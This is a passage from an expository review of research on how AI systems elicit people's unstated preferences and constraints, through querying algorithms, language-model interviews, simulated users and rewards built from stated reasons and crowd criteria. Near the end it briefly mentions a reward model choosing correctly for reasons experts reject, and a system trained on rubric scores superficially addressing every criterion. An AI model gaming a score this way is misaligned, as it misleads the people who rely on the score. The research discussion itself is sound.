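In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the method found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then it had removed only about a third of its uncertainty about the rewards. A simpler method that always asked about the widest gap removed 84% of the uncertainty, but its plans improved more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, the first method needed about 200 questions and asked about only 12% of the 900 rewards.

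Even so, people won't answer 100 questions to book a flight. In the server problem, other computers would answer the questions, so the number is less of an obstacle. The method also assumes that every answer is correct, so one wrong answer could rule out the true reward and invalidate the guarantee.

### Asking which side effects are allowed

Many unstated constraints concern things the system might change while pursuing its goal. For example, a travel assistant might find a cheaper fare by spending the user's air miles or moving a dentist's appointment if the user hasn't said it can't.

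In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) require that the system change only what the user has explicitly said it may change. The system sorts the features of the world into free, locked and unknown, and treats the unknown ones as locked until it has asked about them. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room as quickly as possible. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve opening a door and moving one of two boxes, which might hold something fragile. The slowest route avoids the boxes but still requires opening the door.

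Asking about every object in the building would be tedious, so the robot first works out which permissions could affect its plans. It finds the best plan assuming it may change anything, and notes what that plan would change, here the carpet. It then treats the carpet as locked, plans again and finds that it would now move a box and open a door. It repeats this with different combinations locked until it finds nothing new. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every plan that could be best under some set of permissions. In the example, the robot doesn't need to ask about a third box and another door, because none of these plans would change them.

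The robot may still have more relevant features than the user will tolerate questions about. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider a robot that already has some safe plan and can interrupt the user once, to ask about k features. For each possible set of k features, it imagines the permissions that would make it most regret not having asked about a different set:

regret of a question = max over permissions and other questions of (value after the other question − value after this one)

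where the value is that of the best plan the robot could safely follow after hearing the answer. It asks the question with the smallest regret. Their algorithm provably finds this question and avoids checking most of the alternatives.

They tested the method 1,500 times on a small grid with ten randomly placed carpets and rewards that gave the robot a reason to walk on them. The method always found the best question by this measure, in much less time than an exhaustive search. A simpler method that built the question greedily did well when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets, but did worse than theirs when the robot could ask about more. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, the choice of method made little difference.

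*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the system doesn't yet know of a safe plan. The system has to find one or establish that none exists, and should ask as few questions as possible. Suppose only two itineraries would get the user to a meeting on time. Both need an overnight stay. One also uses up air miles, and the other also moves a dentist's appointment. The assistant thinks the user is 50% likely to accept the overnight stay, 60% likely to accept using the air miles, and 60% likely to accept moving the appointment.

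Asking about the overnight stay first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both itineraries at once. Asking about the air miles first takes 2.24, even though the user will probably say yes. Zhang and colleagues use a rule of thumb that favours features which make the most progress towards proving either that a safe plan exists or that none does. In simulations, this rule needed close to the fewest possible questions and took far less computing time than finding the exact optimum.

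The strict rule makes these methods safe even when they choose questions poorly, since a bad question can only waste the user's time. But both papers assume that permission for one feature is no evidence of permission for another. A person who lets a robot walk on one carpet will probably let it walk on the next, and would find it odd to be asked about the second.

### Events that the user thinks are inevitable

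People also leave things out because they think those things will happen anyway. A traveller who believes that every route to Perth stops in Singapore is looking forward to dinner with a friend there, but asks only for the quickest flight. The assistant knows about a new nonstop flight and books it, so the traveller misses the dinner.

Asking "Anything else?" is unlikely to help here, as with objectives that seem too obvious to mention. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) instead have a household robot ask about specific items, such as whether the user would mind tea made without water. The user gives the robot a goal and a plan, which might include fetching a ladder to reach the good tea leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can work out what the user expected the plan to achieve. The true goal must be part of that expected result, so the robot tries to achieve all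 of it and asks about individual items only when it can't. It needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems, but had to ask about nearly everything in another five, which involved stacking blocks.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require the user's plan. The method identifies bottlenecks, which are states that every route to the goal passes through. Singapore is a bottleneck in the traveller's model of the world but not in the assistant's.

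1. The system takes a set of models of what the user might believe about the task. This set can be very broad.
2. It finds the bottlenecks in each model. To test a state, it imposes a penalty for passing through it that is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still comes out positive, there is a way round the state, so it isn't a bottleneck. Every state that passes the test in some model is a possible hidden subgoal.
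3. It works out which combinations of these subgoals it could actually achieve on the way to the goal. If it can achieve them all, it does so and asks nothing.
4. Otherwise it asks first about those it can't achieve under any plan, such as a stop in a city with no available flights. It then chooses the remaining questions to keep the expected number as low as possible, and stops when it has a plan that covers everything the user might still want or knows that there isn't one.

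Tulli and colleagues prove that this order of questions is optimal. The proof assumes that the user answers truthfully, recognises their own subgoals when asked, and has beliefs that match one of the models. In mazes with 64 states, the system asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 if it asked about every bottleneck. In a layout of four connected rooms, it saved no questions. The calculations took about five minutes even for these small grids.

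The third step can fail a traveller who believes that a stop in Singapore is inevitable but hates the idea. Because the stop is achievable, the assistant would include it without asking, and the traveller would never learn about the nonstop flight. The method protects people who would be unhappy to skip a bottleneck at the expense of people who would be glad to avoid it. The assistant could tell which group the traveller belongs to by asking one more question, but the method is designed to reduce the number of questions.

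Tulli and colleagues also ran a study in which 54 people compared two robots. One asked exhaustive questions, as many as 22, and the other asked a single question about an important bottleneck. About 69% said they would rather buy the second robot. The researchers had told participants what they wanted in each scenario, such as passing the port on the way to a museum, so the result is evidence that people dislike long questionnaires. It doesn't show that the method finds unstated goals that people really have.

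### Features that are not on the list

All of these methods choose questions from a predefined list of candidates. Merker and colleagues assume the robot has a set of candidate features. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone gives the robot its features and that the user understands them. Tulli and colleagues can consider very many beliefs a user might hold, but only about states the system can already represent.

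The guarantees have the same limit. An assistant that knows about price, refunds, duration and the number of stops could reduce its maximum regret to zero and still book a flight that the user hates, for example because the connection involves going through security twice. The assistant has no weight for this, so it calculates zero information gain for any question about it. When the user avoids such connections, the assistant will wrongly conclude that they dislike stops in general, and may then pay a lot extra for a nonstop flight.

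A feature can also be on the list but measured the wrong way. In the kitchen tests, the robot measured its distance from the centre of the stove, so it could pass right by the edge and still record a comfortable distance.

The computation grows quickly with the length of the feature list. Choosing which features a demonstrator neglected means comparing every possible set of them, and the number of sets doubles with each new feature. Eight features give 256 sets, and 30 give more than a billion. This is partly why Merker and colleagues have a language model remove irrelevant features first. In both papers, the model is told to judge what a typical person would consider necessary and to reject any feature whose importance is unclear. This filter is a poor way to find unstated objectives peculiar to one person, since a typical person doesn't have them, though it is reasonable for a coffee cup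 near a bowl of fruit. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether they matter before it collects more data, which would help with any feature that survives the filter.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, a 2022 journal article, considers agents that are unaware of the harm they might cause, such as a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. It proposes learning from users' feedback or changing the environment to reduce the harm. User feedback can at least show that something is wrong, although often only after the harm is done.

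A system can sometimes detect a gap in its list of features without causing any damage. Merker and colleagues mention earlier methods in which a robot checks how well any combination of its weights explains what a person did, and flags behaviour that none of them explains. The flight assistant could offer pairs of tickets that are identical on every listed feature. If the list were complete, the user would choose each ticket about half the time. If the user picks the same one nine times out of ten, they must be responding to something else. The assistant still won't know what that is, and it can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list, so it has to let the user describe it in their own words.

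## Interviews conducted by language models

A language model could ask the traveller, "What was your worst connection, and what was wrong with it?" If the traveller says they had to go through security twice, the model can ask whether avoiding a second check is worth $100, even though nobody listed security checks as a feature.

Researchers have tested interviews conducted by language models since 2023. People find them fairly easy, and in some tasks their answers predict their choices better than instructions they write on their own. There is less evidence that methods for improving the models' questions work on real people, because researchers have tested most of them on simulated users.

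### Five minutes with GPT-4

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model writes its own questions and can base each one on earlier answers. Like GATE, written instructions let people say anything they like, but nobody follows up on what they leave out. Older interactive methods follow up only by asking people to label more examples.

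A good interview has to be short as well as informative, so the goal is to minimise, on average over users,

α × cost of the interview + β × disagreement between the system's decisions and the user's

where α and β set how much each matters. Suppose a one-minute interview leads to 20 wrong bookings in 100, and a ten-minute interview leads to 15. If a minute and a wrong booking count equally, the short interview wins by 21 to 25. If a wrong booking counts three times as much, the long one wins by 55 to 61. Li and colleagues didn't optimise this formula directly. They fixed the time at five minutes and compared how well different methods did.

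Before each question, GPT-4 received a description of the task and the conversation so far. Its instructions were to ask whatever would reveal most, to cover new ground, and to keep the question small and free of jargon. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question:

- an invented example to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking that the person might or might not want to read
- a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health
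- an open-ended question, such as what the person does in their free time and why they like it

After the interview, the person answered yes or no to a set of new cases. GPT-4 read the conversation and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The final measure counted how much this score had risen throughout the five minutes, so a method that learned quickly did better than one that reached the same score later.

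Each of the 388 participants did one task with one method, so each group had about 20 to 30 people. Some groups wrote instructions for up to five minutes instead of being interviewed.

| Task | New cases | Open-ended interview compared with written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Which news articles to read | 16 articles | Better |
| When it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread | 28 situations | About the same |
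| Which strings look like valid email addresses | 54 strings | Better |

In the news task, open-ended questions also beat asking people to label real articles. The email result is less impressive because the written instructions there made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information did. Only the interviews that used invented examples gave a statistically significant improvement over no information. The advantage of interviews was often not significant in scores from the end of the full five minutes, so part of the benefit is speed.

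Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran these experiments with a version of GPT-4 from June of that year and first published them under the same title. Today's models are far more capable and may ask better questions, but what people forget to mention has probably changed less.

### Considerations that people had not anticipated

People who wrote instructions overestimated how much they had covered. In the news task, they rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the new articles and 3.9 afterwards. In the bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. This fits the earlier finding that business students left out about half of their objectives without noticing.

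Participants also rated how much the interview had raised issues they hadn't considered. These ratings were higher for bread and emails than for news, probably because most people know roughly what they like to read but have never thought about every reason someone might steal bread. Yet in the bread task, interviews did no better than written instructions. Raising a new consideration is therefore not enough, since the person may decide that it doesn't matter, or the model may be unable to weigh it correctly against the others. With about 30 people per method, the experiment could also have missed a modest advantage.

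### Calculating the next question

GATE relies on the model's judgement of which question would be most informative. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) replaced that judgement with a calculation in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. They used their system, OPEN, to choose news articles.

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
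2. A separate statistical model starts with a range of possible weights for each feature, wider for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers pairs of imaginary articles, each with two of the ten features, and picks the pair with the highest information gain. There are 990 possible pairs.
4. GPT-4 turns the pair into an ordinary question and writes an example of each article.
5. The statistical model updates the weights, using the Bradley–Terry model, and the process repeats.

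About 40 people tried each version for five minutes, then chose between the articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. OPEN learned more than any of the alternatives. Given the same answers, the statistical model made better predictions than GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4 was poor at keeping track of how much each feature mattered. The wording also made a difference, since people who had to interpret the raw lists of features themselves did worse, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

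OPEN loses some of the advantages of interviews, though. When GPT-4 made all the predictions, its open-ended questions worked far better than pairs of articles, but OPEN can't use open-ended answers to update its ten weights. GPT-4 also writes the list of features before any interaction with the user, so a flight assistant built this way might list refunds and legroom but would probably miss the second security check.

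### Training a model to ask

Another approach is to train the model that asks the questions. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) had a small model, Mistral 7B, interview a larger model playing a character. GPT-4 had invented the characters, who wanted help with everyday tasks such as preparing for a job interview, and had written a personalised answer for each of the 25,500 combinations of character and task.

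For each training combination, the interviewer held ten conversations of up to three questions. The researchers kept the one that did most to raise

log P(GPT-4's personalised answer, given the task and the conversation)

according to the original Mistral model. They then trained Mistral on the best conversations and repeated the process. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's 72% of the time. With other models playing the characters, the best figures were 65% and 62%.

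Better questions explain only part of this gain, and much of it came from learning to use the replies. When the original model wrote final answers from both its own conversations and the trained interviewer's, the trained interviewer's conversations led to the better answer at most 57% of the time. The researchers had to train the model on its final answers as well as its questions, because otherwise it lost the ability to answer and just kept asking questions.

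The target answers also bring in personal details oddly. One character is an astrophysicist who sails and receives anonymous letters, and GPT-4's advice on her job interview mentions both the sailing and the letters. An interviewer trained towards such answers learns to ask about hobbies whether or not they matter to the task.

### When asking makes the answer worse

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested whether leading models could discover how a person wanted something explained. They took questions from ten existing tests, in subjects from mathematics to medicine, and paired them with invented people. One person might want plain language and reassurance, another a formal definition. For each answer, they calculated

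alignment = Σ (importance of the preference × how well the answer meets it)

and placed the result on a scale where 0 is the model's ordinary answer and 100 is its answer when told all the preferences in advance. The simulated user answered truthfully but volunteered nothing, and the model could have up to five turns.

Of 210 combinations of model and subject, 61 (29%) scored below 0, meaning that the model questioned the user and then produced an answer that suited them less than its ordinary one. Six of these scores were within one point of zero, so not every case was a clear failure. Models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But forcing them to ask more made their answers in mathematics and science worse.

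Personalising also reduced accuracy, from 65.2% for ordinary answers to 60.1% after an interview. Accuracy was 61.8% when the model was given the preferences from the start, so the conversation itself caused only a small part of the drop. The 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark covers preferences about how to explain an answer rather than what the user wants to achieve. These are closer to a traveller's preference for a short email about a flight than to a preference for a refundable ticket.

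### One score for a whole conversation

Reinforcement learning, in which the model holds a conversation, writes an answer, receives a score and adjusts, works poorly as a way to improve on this. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*.

Suppose a flight assistant asks about refunds, baggage, seats, meals and favourite airlines, then books a ticket that scores 80. In another conversation it asks five different questions and books a ticket that scores 60. Training makes all five questions from the first conversation more likely, even if only the one about refunds helped. Enough conversations would separate the useful questions from the rest, but there are about 6.4 million ways to ask five of 25 questions in order, and the best second question also depends on the first answer. Training can much more easily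 find one sequence that does tolerably well for everyone. Something like this happened on a set of mathematics problems, where the trained model asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

The profiles used to calculate the final score list each user's preferences separately, so they contain much more information. Bose and colleagues' method, Pep, learns from those lists which preferences tend to go together. If a new user dislikes a conversational tone, Pep infers that they may want formal definitions and asks about that next. After five questions, Pep predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and GPT-4.1 uses that profile to write the answer.

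On four subjects from PrefDisco, with the same 0 to 100 scale, the results were as follows.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompted model asks | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| No questions, average user's profile | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Pep | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

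Pep averaged 80.8 with about 10,000 parameters, while the reinforcement learning model averaged 68.5 with 8 billion. This is good evidence that detailed feedback helps, but it doesn't prove that the single score fully explains reinforcement learning's lower average, because none of the alternatives was a model rewarded for what each question revealed.

The most surprising result is in the third row, where assuming that everyone is average outperformed reinforcement learning in three of four subjects. Asking five questions with Pep improved on that assumption by only about five points. Choosing the questions cleverly instead of at random saved about one question per conversation.

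For unstated objectives, though, those few points may matter most. Bose and colleagues give the example of a pregnant woman who asks what to do about a headache. She needs to avoid ibuprofen but may not know it, so she won't mention her pregnancy unless asked. Advice based on an average profile could be dangerous for her. Their test doesn't measure how well Pep handles very unusual needs, because they removed preferences held by three or fewer users. Pep also needs complete profiles of many earlier users. Language models wrote the profiles used in the test, and real people's preferences may not correlate as neatly.

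### Turning answers into written rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that condenses a long conversation about what someone wants into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". The list is easier to use than the full conversation.

CLIPR starts with about ten example requests and the possible responses to each, without being told which response the user would prefer. It looks for differences between the responses that the user hasn't yet mentioned, asks the user about them, and then writes rules. These rules go into the prompt whenever the system makes a decision.

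If the system's recent accuracy then falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its usual level, it may ask the user another question and revise the rules. It keeps a revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made since the last change. To test this check, Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers. The system accepted only 8 of 33 proposed revisions.

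The main tests used three sets of household tasks and an invented user with fixed preferences.

| Task | No information about the user | GATE | Best other method | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50.3% | 64.0% | 82.8% | 83.3% |
| Putting objects away | 28.0% | 33.8% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| Fetching food and drink | 30.8% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 67.1% |

These figures are averages over four language models, whose results varied a lot, so the narrow leads in the first two rows don't mean much. In the first row, the closest competitor had also seen the correct answers to its examples.

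Thirty people then tried the system on kitchen requests. In 14 situations like those in the examples, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time and GATE 69.5%. In 41 less familiar situations, CLIPR chose correctly 87.3% of the time and GATE 85.3%. Hyk and Saisubramanian attribute CLIPR's advantage to the written rules, but CLIPR could also ask for clarification after making mistakes, whereas GATE's interview ended before the test began. A fairer comparison would give both systems the same feedback.

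A user can read and correct a list of rules, and the same list often works with a different language model. But a short rule can leave out the reason for it. If the interview had shown that a traveller needs refunds only for work trips, the rule "Prefer refundable tickets" would serve them badly on holiday trips.

The systems differ in whether they train anything before they meet the user, and in what the user's answers then change.

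| System | Training beforehand | What the user's answers change |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | None | The conversation in the prompt |
| OPEN | None | Ten weights outside the language model |
| STaR-GATE | Trains the interviewer on simulated conversations | The conversation in the prompt |
| Pep | Fits a small statistical model to other users' profiles | The predicted profile in the prompt |
| CLIPR | None | The written rules in the prompt |

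None of them retrains the language model on what a particular user says.

### Simulated users who already know what they want

Training an interviewer takes thousands of conversations, so researchers usually have a language model play the user. The simulated user receives a list of preferences and reveals them when asked. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals a hidden detail only if a question matches it. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), the simulated user plays a shopper with private requirements, such as a maximum price of 20, and answers only the exact question asked.

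These users resemble people who leave things out because they seem too obvious to mention. The users in *AcCoRD* (2026) are more like people who need a reminder, because they reveal some preferences only when the assistant raises the specific subject and deflect general questions. But all of these users have their answers ready, so they never struggle to put a preference into words or discover while talking that they don't have one. *Beyond expert users* (2026) partly addresses this by starting its simulated users with few preferences and adding more as the assistant explains things, asks questions or recommends items, though a program still decides which preferences each action unlocks.

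Simulated users also talk differently from real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 49.0% of messages from one GPT-4o customer simulator were polite and 1.0% were short. For real people, the figures were 15.3% and 29.0%. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users on coding and writing tasks. People also often change and extend their requests. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a simulator trained on real users' messages added demands that weren't in its instructions, but simulators based on ordinary chat models never did.

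The difference affects what an assistant learns. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare them. The assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model beat the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58% of the time. Using a larger role-playing model didn't help. The experiment covered general conversation, not interviews about preferences, but STaR-GATE used the same kind of role-playing user, so its 72% result may be weak evidence of how it would do with people.

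CLIPR's results give a more direct warning, because Hyk and Saisubramanian tested it on both kinds of user.

| User and situations | CLIPR | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Real people, familiar | 84.0% | 69.5% |
| Simulated user, familiar | 94.6% | 100.0% |
| Real people, less familiar | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Simulated user, less familiar | 97.6% | 96.3% |

Both systems did better with the simulated user than with real people, and in familiar situations their ranking reversed. GATE could ask the simulated user 15 questions but real people only five, which may explain some of the reversal. In the original GATE experiments, simulated users helped predict which methods would work best for news and emails, but not for moral judgements.

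### Leading questions, polite answers and fatigue

An interviewer can influence the answers it gets. To check for this, Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often people said yes to each new case after an interview and after writing instructions. The rates were similar, so the interviews didn't seem to push everyone in one direction. The check would have missed changes that cancelled out, such as some people becoming more tolerant of stealing bread and others becoming less tolerant.

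An interviewer's choice of subject can mislead even if no single question does. One participant told an interviewer based on Mixtral, an open-weight model, that they liked post-apocalyptic fiction. More than ten turns later, the questions were still about that subject. The participant asked to talk about running instead, and the next question was about how running builds resilience for emergencies. A reader of that conversation would overestimate how much the participant cared about disaster planning. In the OPEN study, a participant complained that GPT-4 ignored much of what they said, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

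The same participant with the Mixtral interviewer turned down several suggestions politely, with remarks such as "Interesting, but no". A model could easily mistake politeness for interest, and people may also agree with a suggestion because it sounds sensible. In the CLIPR study, 29 of 30 participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences, although decisions based on those rules were wrong about one time in seven. People can approve a reasonable-looking list without much thought. A flight assistant could test for this tendency to agree by asking some travellers whether they want refundable tickets and others whether they'd be happy without them. It could also avoid suggesting an answer by asking, "What would you want to happen if your plans changed?"

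Five-minute interviews did not seriously tire GATE participants, who found them no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less so. But these participants were paid, and someone booking a flight may give up after two questions. Participants in the OPEN study were annoyed when GPT-4 repeated a question. Most of an interview's benefit also seems to come early, since results on PrefDisco levelled off after three to five turns. An assistant that can ask only three questions should probably ask about needs that differ a lot between people and where a wrong guess would have serious consequences, and use ordinary defaults for the rest.

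### Answers that don't predict choices

People can describe their own preferences wrongly even when they answer honestly and take their time. One GATE participant wrote that an email address "should finish with .com or co.uk", then accepted one that ended in .edu. Another said that the part after the @ sign didn't need a full stop. This didn't rule out addresses that had one, but GPT-4o, a newer model, took the answer to mean that the participant would reject them. The older GPT-4 correctly predicted that the participant would accept them. A model that follows people's statements more closely can predict their choices less well, and the interviews lost their advantage in the email task when GPT-4o made the predictions.

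In the OPEN study, participants' own rankings of the ten features poorly predicted which articles they chose. The weights that OPEN learned from their answers did better. An interview can still identify the right features, such as the second security check, and comparisons can then be used to learn their weights.

The flight assistant could end its interview by showing three real itineraries and predicting which one the traveller will pick. If a traveller who asked for refundable tickets picks a non-refundable one, the assistant can ask why. CLIPR does something similar after its first interview, but it assumes that the user will accept or correct every decision it makes.

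## Turning stated reasons and criteria into a reward

Suppose the traveller picks a refundable ticket and explains, "I might have to cancel." The Bradley–Terry model uses only the choice, but researchers have found several ways to train on the reason as well. Some ask which features decided a single choice. Others collect written criteria from many people and use them to score a system's answers.

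### Asking which features mattered

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) add two questions to each comparison. The person says which option is better on each feature, such as price or the number of stops, and describes the features that mattered to the choice.

The answers about separate features go straight into the loss. The reward is a weighted sum of feature scores, and Peng and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each of these scores as well as to the whole reward. The model then minimises

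loss = (1 − λ) × loss on whole choices + λ × loss on feature answers

where λ sets how much the feature answers count. A λ of 0.5 worked best. The feature answers show which way each feature pulls, such as whether the person likes or dislikes stops, and the whole choices show how much each feature counts against the others.

The description of what mattered produces new comparisons. Recall the travel site where every refundable ticket had a blue logo and every other ticket a red one, so the choices revealed only that a refund and a blue logo were together worth 3. Suppose the user always says that the refund decided it. Peng and colleagues assume that any feature the person leaves out was irrelevant to that choice, so they add a copy of the comparison with the logos swapped and the same winner. The original pairs then imply

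refund weight + logo weight = 3

and the copies imply

refund weight − logo weight = 3

so the refund weight is 3 and the logo weight is 0. The user's short explanation has separated two features that no number of choices on that site could separate. Each unmentioned feature that differs also doubles the number of comparisons, so a person who names one of six features can supply 32 comparisons with a single choice.

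In simulations with mushrooms that varied in six ways, this method needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward than learning from choices alone, especially when only a few features mattered. It also did better when the choices were between flights and GPT-4 identified the relevant features from descriptions people had written. A study of 36 people choosing between mushrooms found no sign that describing the important features took longer than choosing alone, though the groups had only 12 people each. The researchers told participants which mushrooms to prefer, so participants did not have to work out their own objectives.

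The method's weak point is its assumption that people mention everything that matters to them. Business students left out about half of their objectives when they had a blank page and plenty of time. Suppose a user picks a refundable ticket for $450 over a non-refundable one for $500 and says only that it was cheaper. The method adds a copy of this comparison in which the user prefers a non-refundable ticket for $450 to a refundable one for $500. With a refund weight of 3, the user would make that choice only about 8% of the time. The method treats the user's silence as evidence that refunds don't matter, which defeats the aim of finding unstated objectives.

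The assistant could avoid this by asking, before it adds the copy, "Would you still have taken the cheaper ticket if it had been the non-refundable one?" Peng and colleagues also acknowledge a practical limit. Swapping the logos of two tickets is easy, but nobody can cleanly swap the toxicity of two written answers.

### Learning from written explanations

Some companies ask chatbot raters to explain their judgements in a paragraph. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turned such paragraphs from more than 7,000 raters into training data. A language model broke each paragraph into principles, each with a yes-or-no verdict, such as "includes inline comments: no" for a piece of code. The reward model then learned to judge whether an answer satisfies a given principle. It beat Bradley–Terry models trained on matching data, and a developer can choose which principle it applies.

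The researchers kept only about 100,000 of the 1.2 million principles they extracted. Each had to resemble something that every other rater of the same answer had mentioned. This filter removes misreadings and odd opinions, but it also removes any objective that only one rater held or noticed.

A reward model can also predict raters' choices correctly for reasons that the raters would reject. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants adverts of up to 100 characters for something called Tips. An expert preferred one set of adverts because the other left out the name and went over the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini made the same choice, but because the preferred set included emoji and a claim to be under 100 characters. The larger o3 identified both the missing name and the excess length.

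To discourage lucky guesses, they trained a reward model to list its reasons before choosing, and rewarded it by

reward = match with the expert's reasons × (1 if it picks the expert's choice, 0 if not)

so the right choice earns nothing if none of the reasons match. The share of experts' reasons that the model found rose to 37%, compared with 25% after training on choices alone. It also did better than the choice-only version on two tests of judgement, and a system trained with it improved by 7% on creative writing. The method treats the expert's explanation as correct, although people can be wrong about why they chose something, as the shoppers with the stockings were.

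### CoVal: criteria from a crowd

*CoVal*, an OpenAI project (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), collected rankings and criteria from about 1,000 people in 19 countries to find out why people rank answers differently. Each person saw up to 20 contentious prompts, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy.

1. They ranked four answers that a language model had written from different points of view.
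2. They rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A negative rating meant that an answer should avoid something, and a larger number meant that the person cared more.
3. If they wished, they wrote criteria of their own and rated those too.

After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. The criteria for each prompt form a rubric, which is used to score outputs. On basic income, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and they objected to any hint that poorer people are lazy. A ranking could have revealed that objection only if one of the four answers had contained such a hint.

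The full version of the dataset keeps every usable criterion, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including those that conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the answer should avoid religious commentary, while another is that it should include the Islamic context. A shorter version, called the core, merges similar criteria and keeps up to four that are popular and compatible, so it mostly reflects the dominant views.

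In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and the answer's score is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest sum any answer could achieve. In the core version, the score is simply the share of criteria met.

The fourth root gives popular criteria only a little more weight. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 also contributes 10. Participants didn't see the criteria that others wrote, so each of those criteria has only one rating. Fifteen other people might have shared the concern and also rated it 10, which would have doubled its contribution.

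### How well the criteria predict choices

To test the scores, 982 people ranked answers to 140 of the prompts. Of these, 685 had helped write the criteria and 297 were new, from 31 countries. Each prompt had three answers: the crowd's original favourite, a rewrite that followed some of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only to be more helpful and clear.

| What the scores had to predict | Full version | Core version |
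|---|---|---|
| One person's choice between two new answers | Just over 60% | Just over 60% |
| The crowd's order for two new answers | 75% | 76% |
| The crowd's order for two original answers | 61% | 58% |

Guessing would give 50% in every row. The scores did about equally well with people who had written the criteria and people who hadn't.

No score can match everyone's choices when people disagree, so matching just over 60% of them is a better result than it seems. Suppose 72% of people prefer one answer in a typical pair. The best possible score would then match 72% of choices, and two people picked at random would agree 0.72² + 0.28² = 60% of the time. A score that picks the more popular answer in 75% of pairs would match 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 61% of individual choices, close to the real result. So as a rough estimate, the criteria predict a person's choice about as well as another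 person's choice would. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another more often, about 73% of the time, but OpenAI hadn't picked their prompts to divide people.

The 75% probably overstates how well the criteria work, since one of the three answers had been rewritten to follow them, so the figure partly measures whether people like answers improved in that way. The figure was only 61% on the original answers, even though people had written the criteria while looking at those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers differ too much for a direct comparison.

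The ready-made criteria may also have influenced what people wrote. Hitzig and colleagues recognise this risk, but they had no group that wrote criteria without seeing the ready-made ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. In the earlier experiments, business students who saw sample objectives missed more of their own. Asking people to write their own criteria before rating the ready-made ones would reduce the problem. A later round could then show each person's criteria to the others, to find out how many people share a concern that only one of them thought to mention.

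Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare OpenAI's models, not to train one. They warn that a system trained to raise its score might produce long answers that address every criterion superficially.

### Reasons and general values in one constitution

Some developers train models on a constitution, a written list of principles. The model revises its answers to fit the principles, and an AI judge uses the same principles to choose between answers. In inverse constitutional AI, a language model guesses the principles from people's choices alone. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how such guesses can go wrong.

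In one example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask what this means. The rater prefers the longer one because the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase the question in English, seemed a little snarky. Without that reason, the obvious guess is that the rater wanted more detail, and a system trained on that guess would learn to write more instead of learning to be less dismissive.

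The Grounded Constitutional AI method starts from two kinds of text: the reasons raters gave for preferring particular answers in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and the general descriptions of good AI behaviour that people wrote for PRISM before they talked to any chatbot. The method then has four steps.

1. A language model rewrites each reason or description as one or more general principles.
2. The method groups principles with similar meanings.
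3. A language model summarises the five most typical principles in each group as one.
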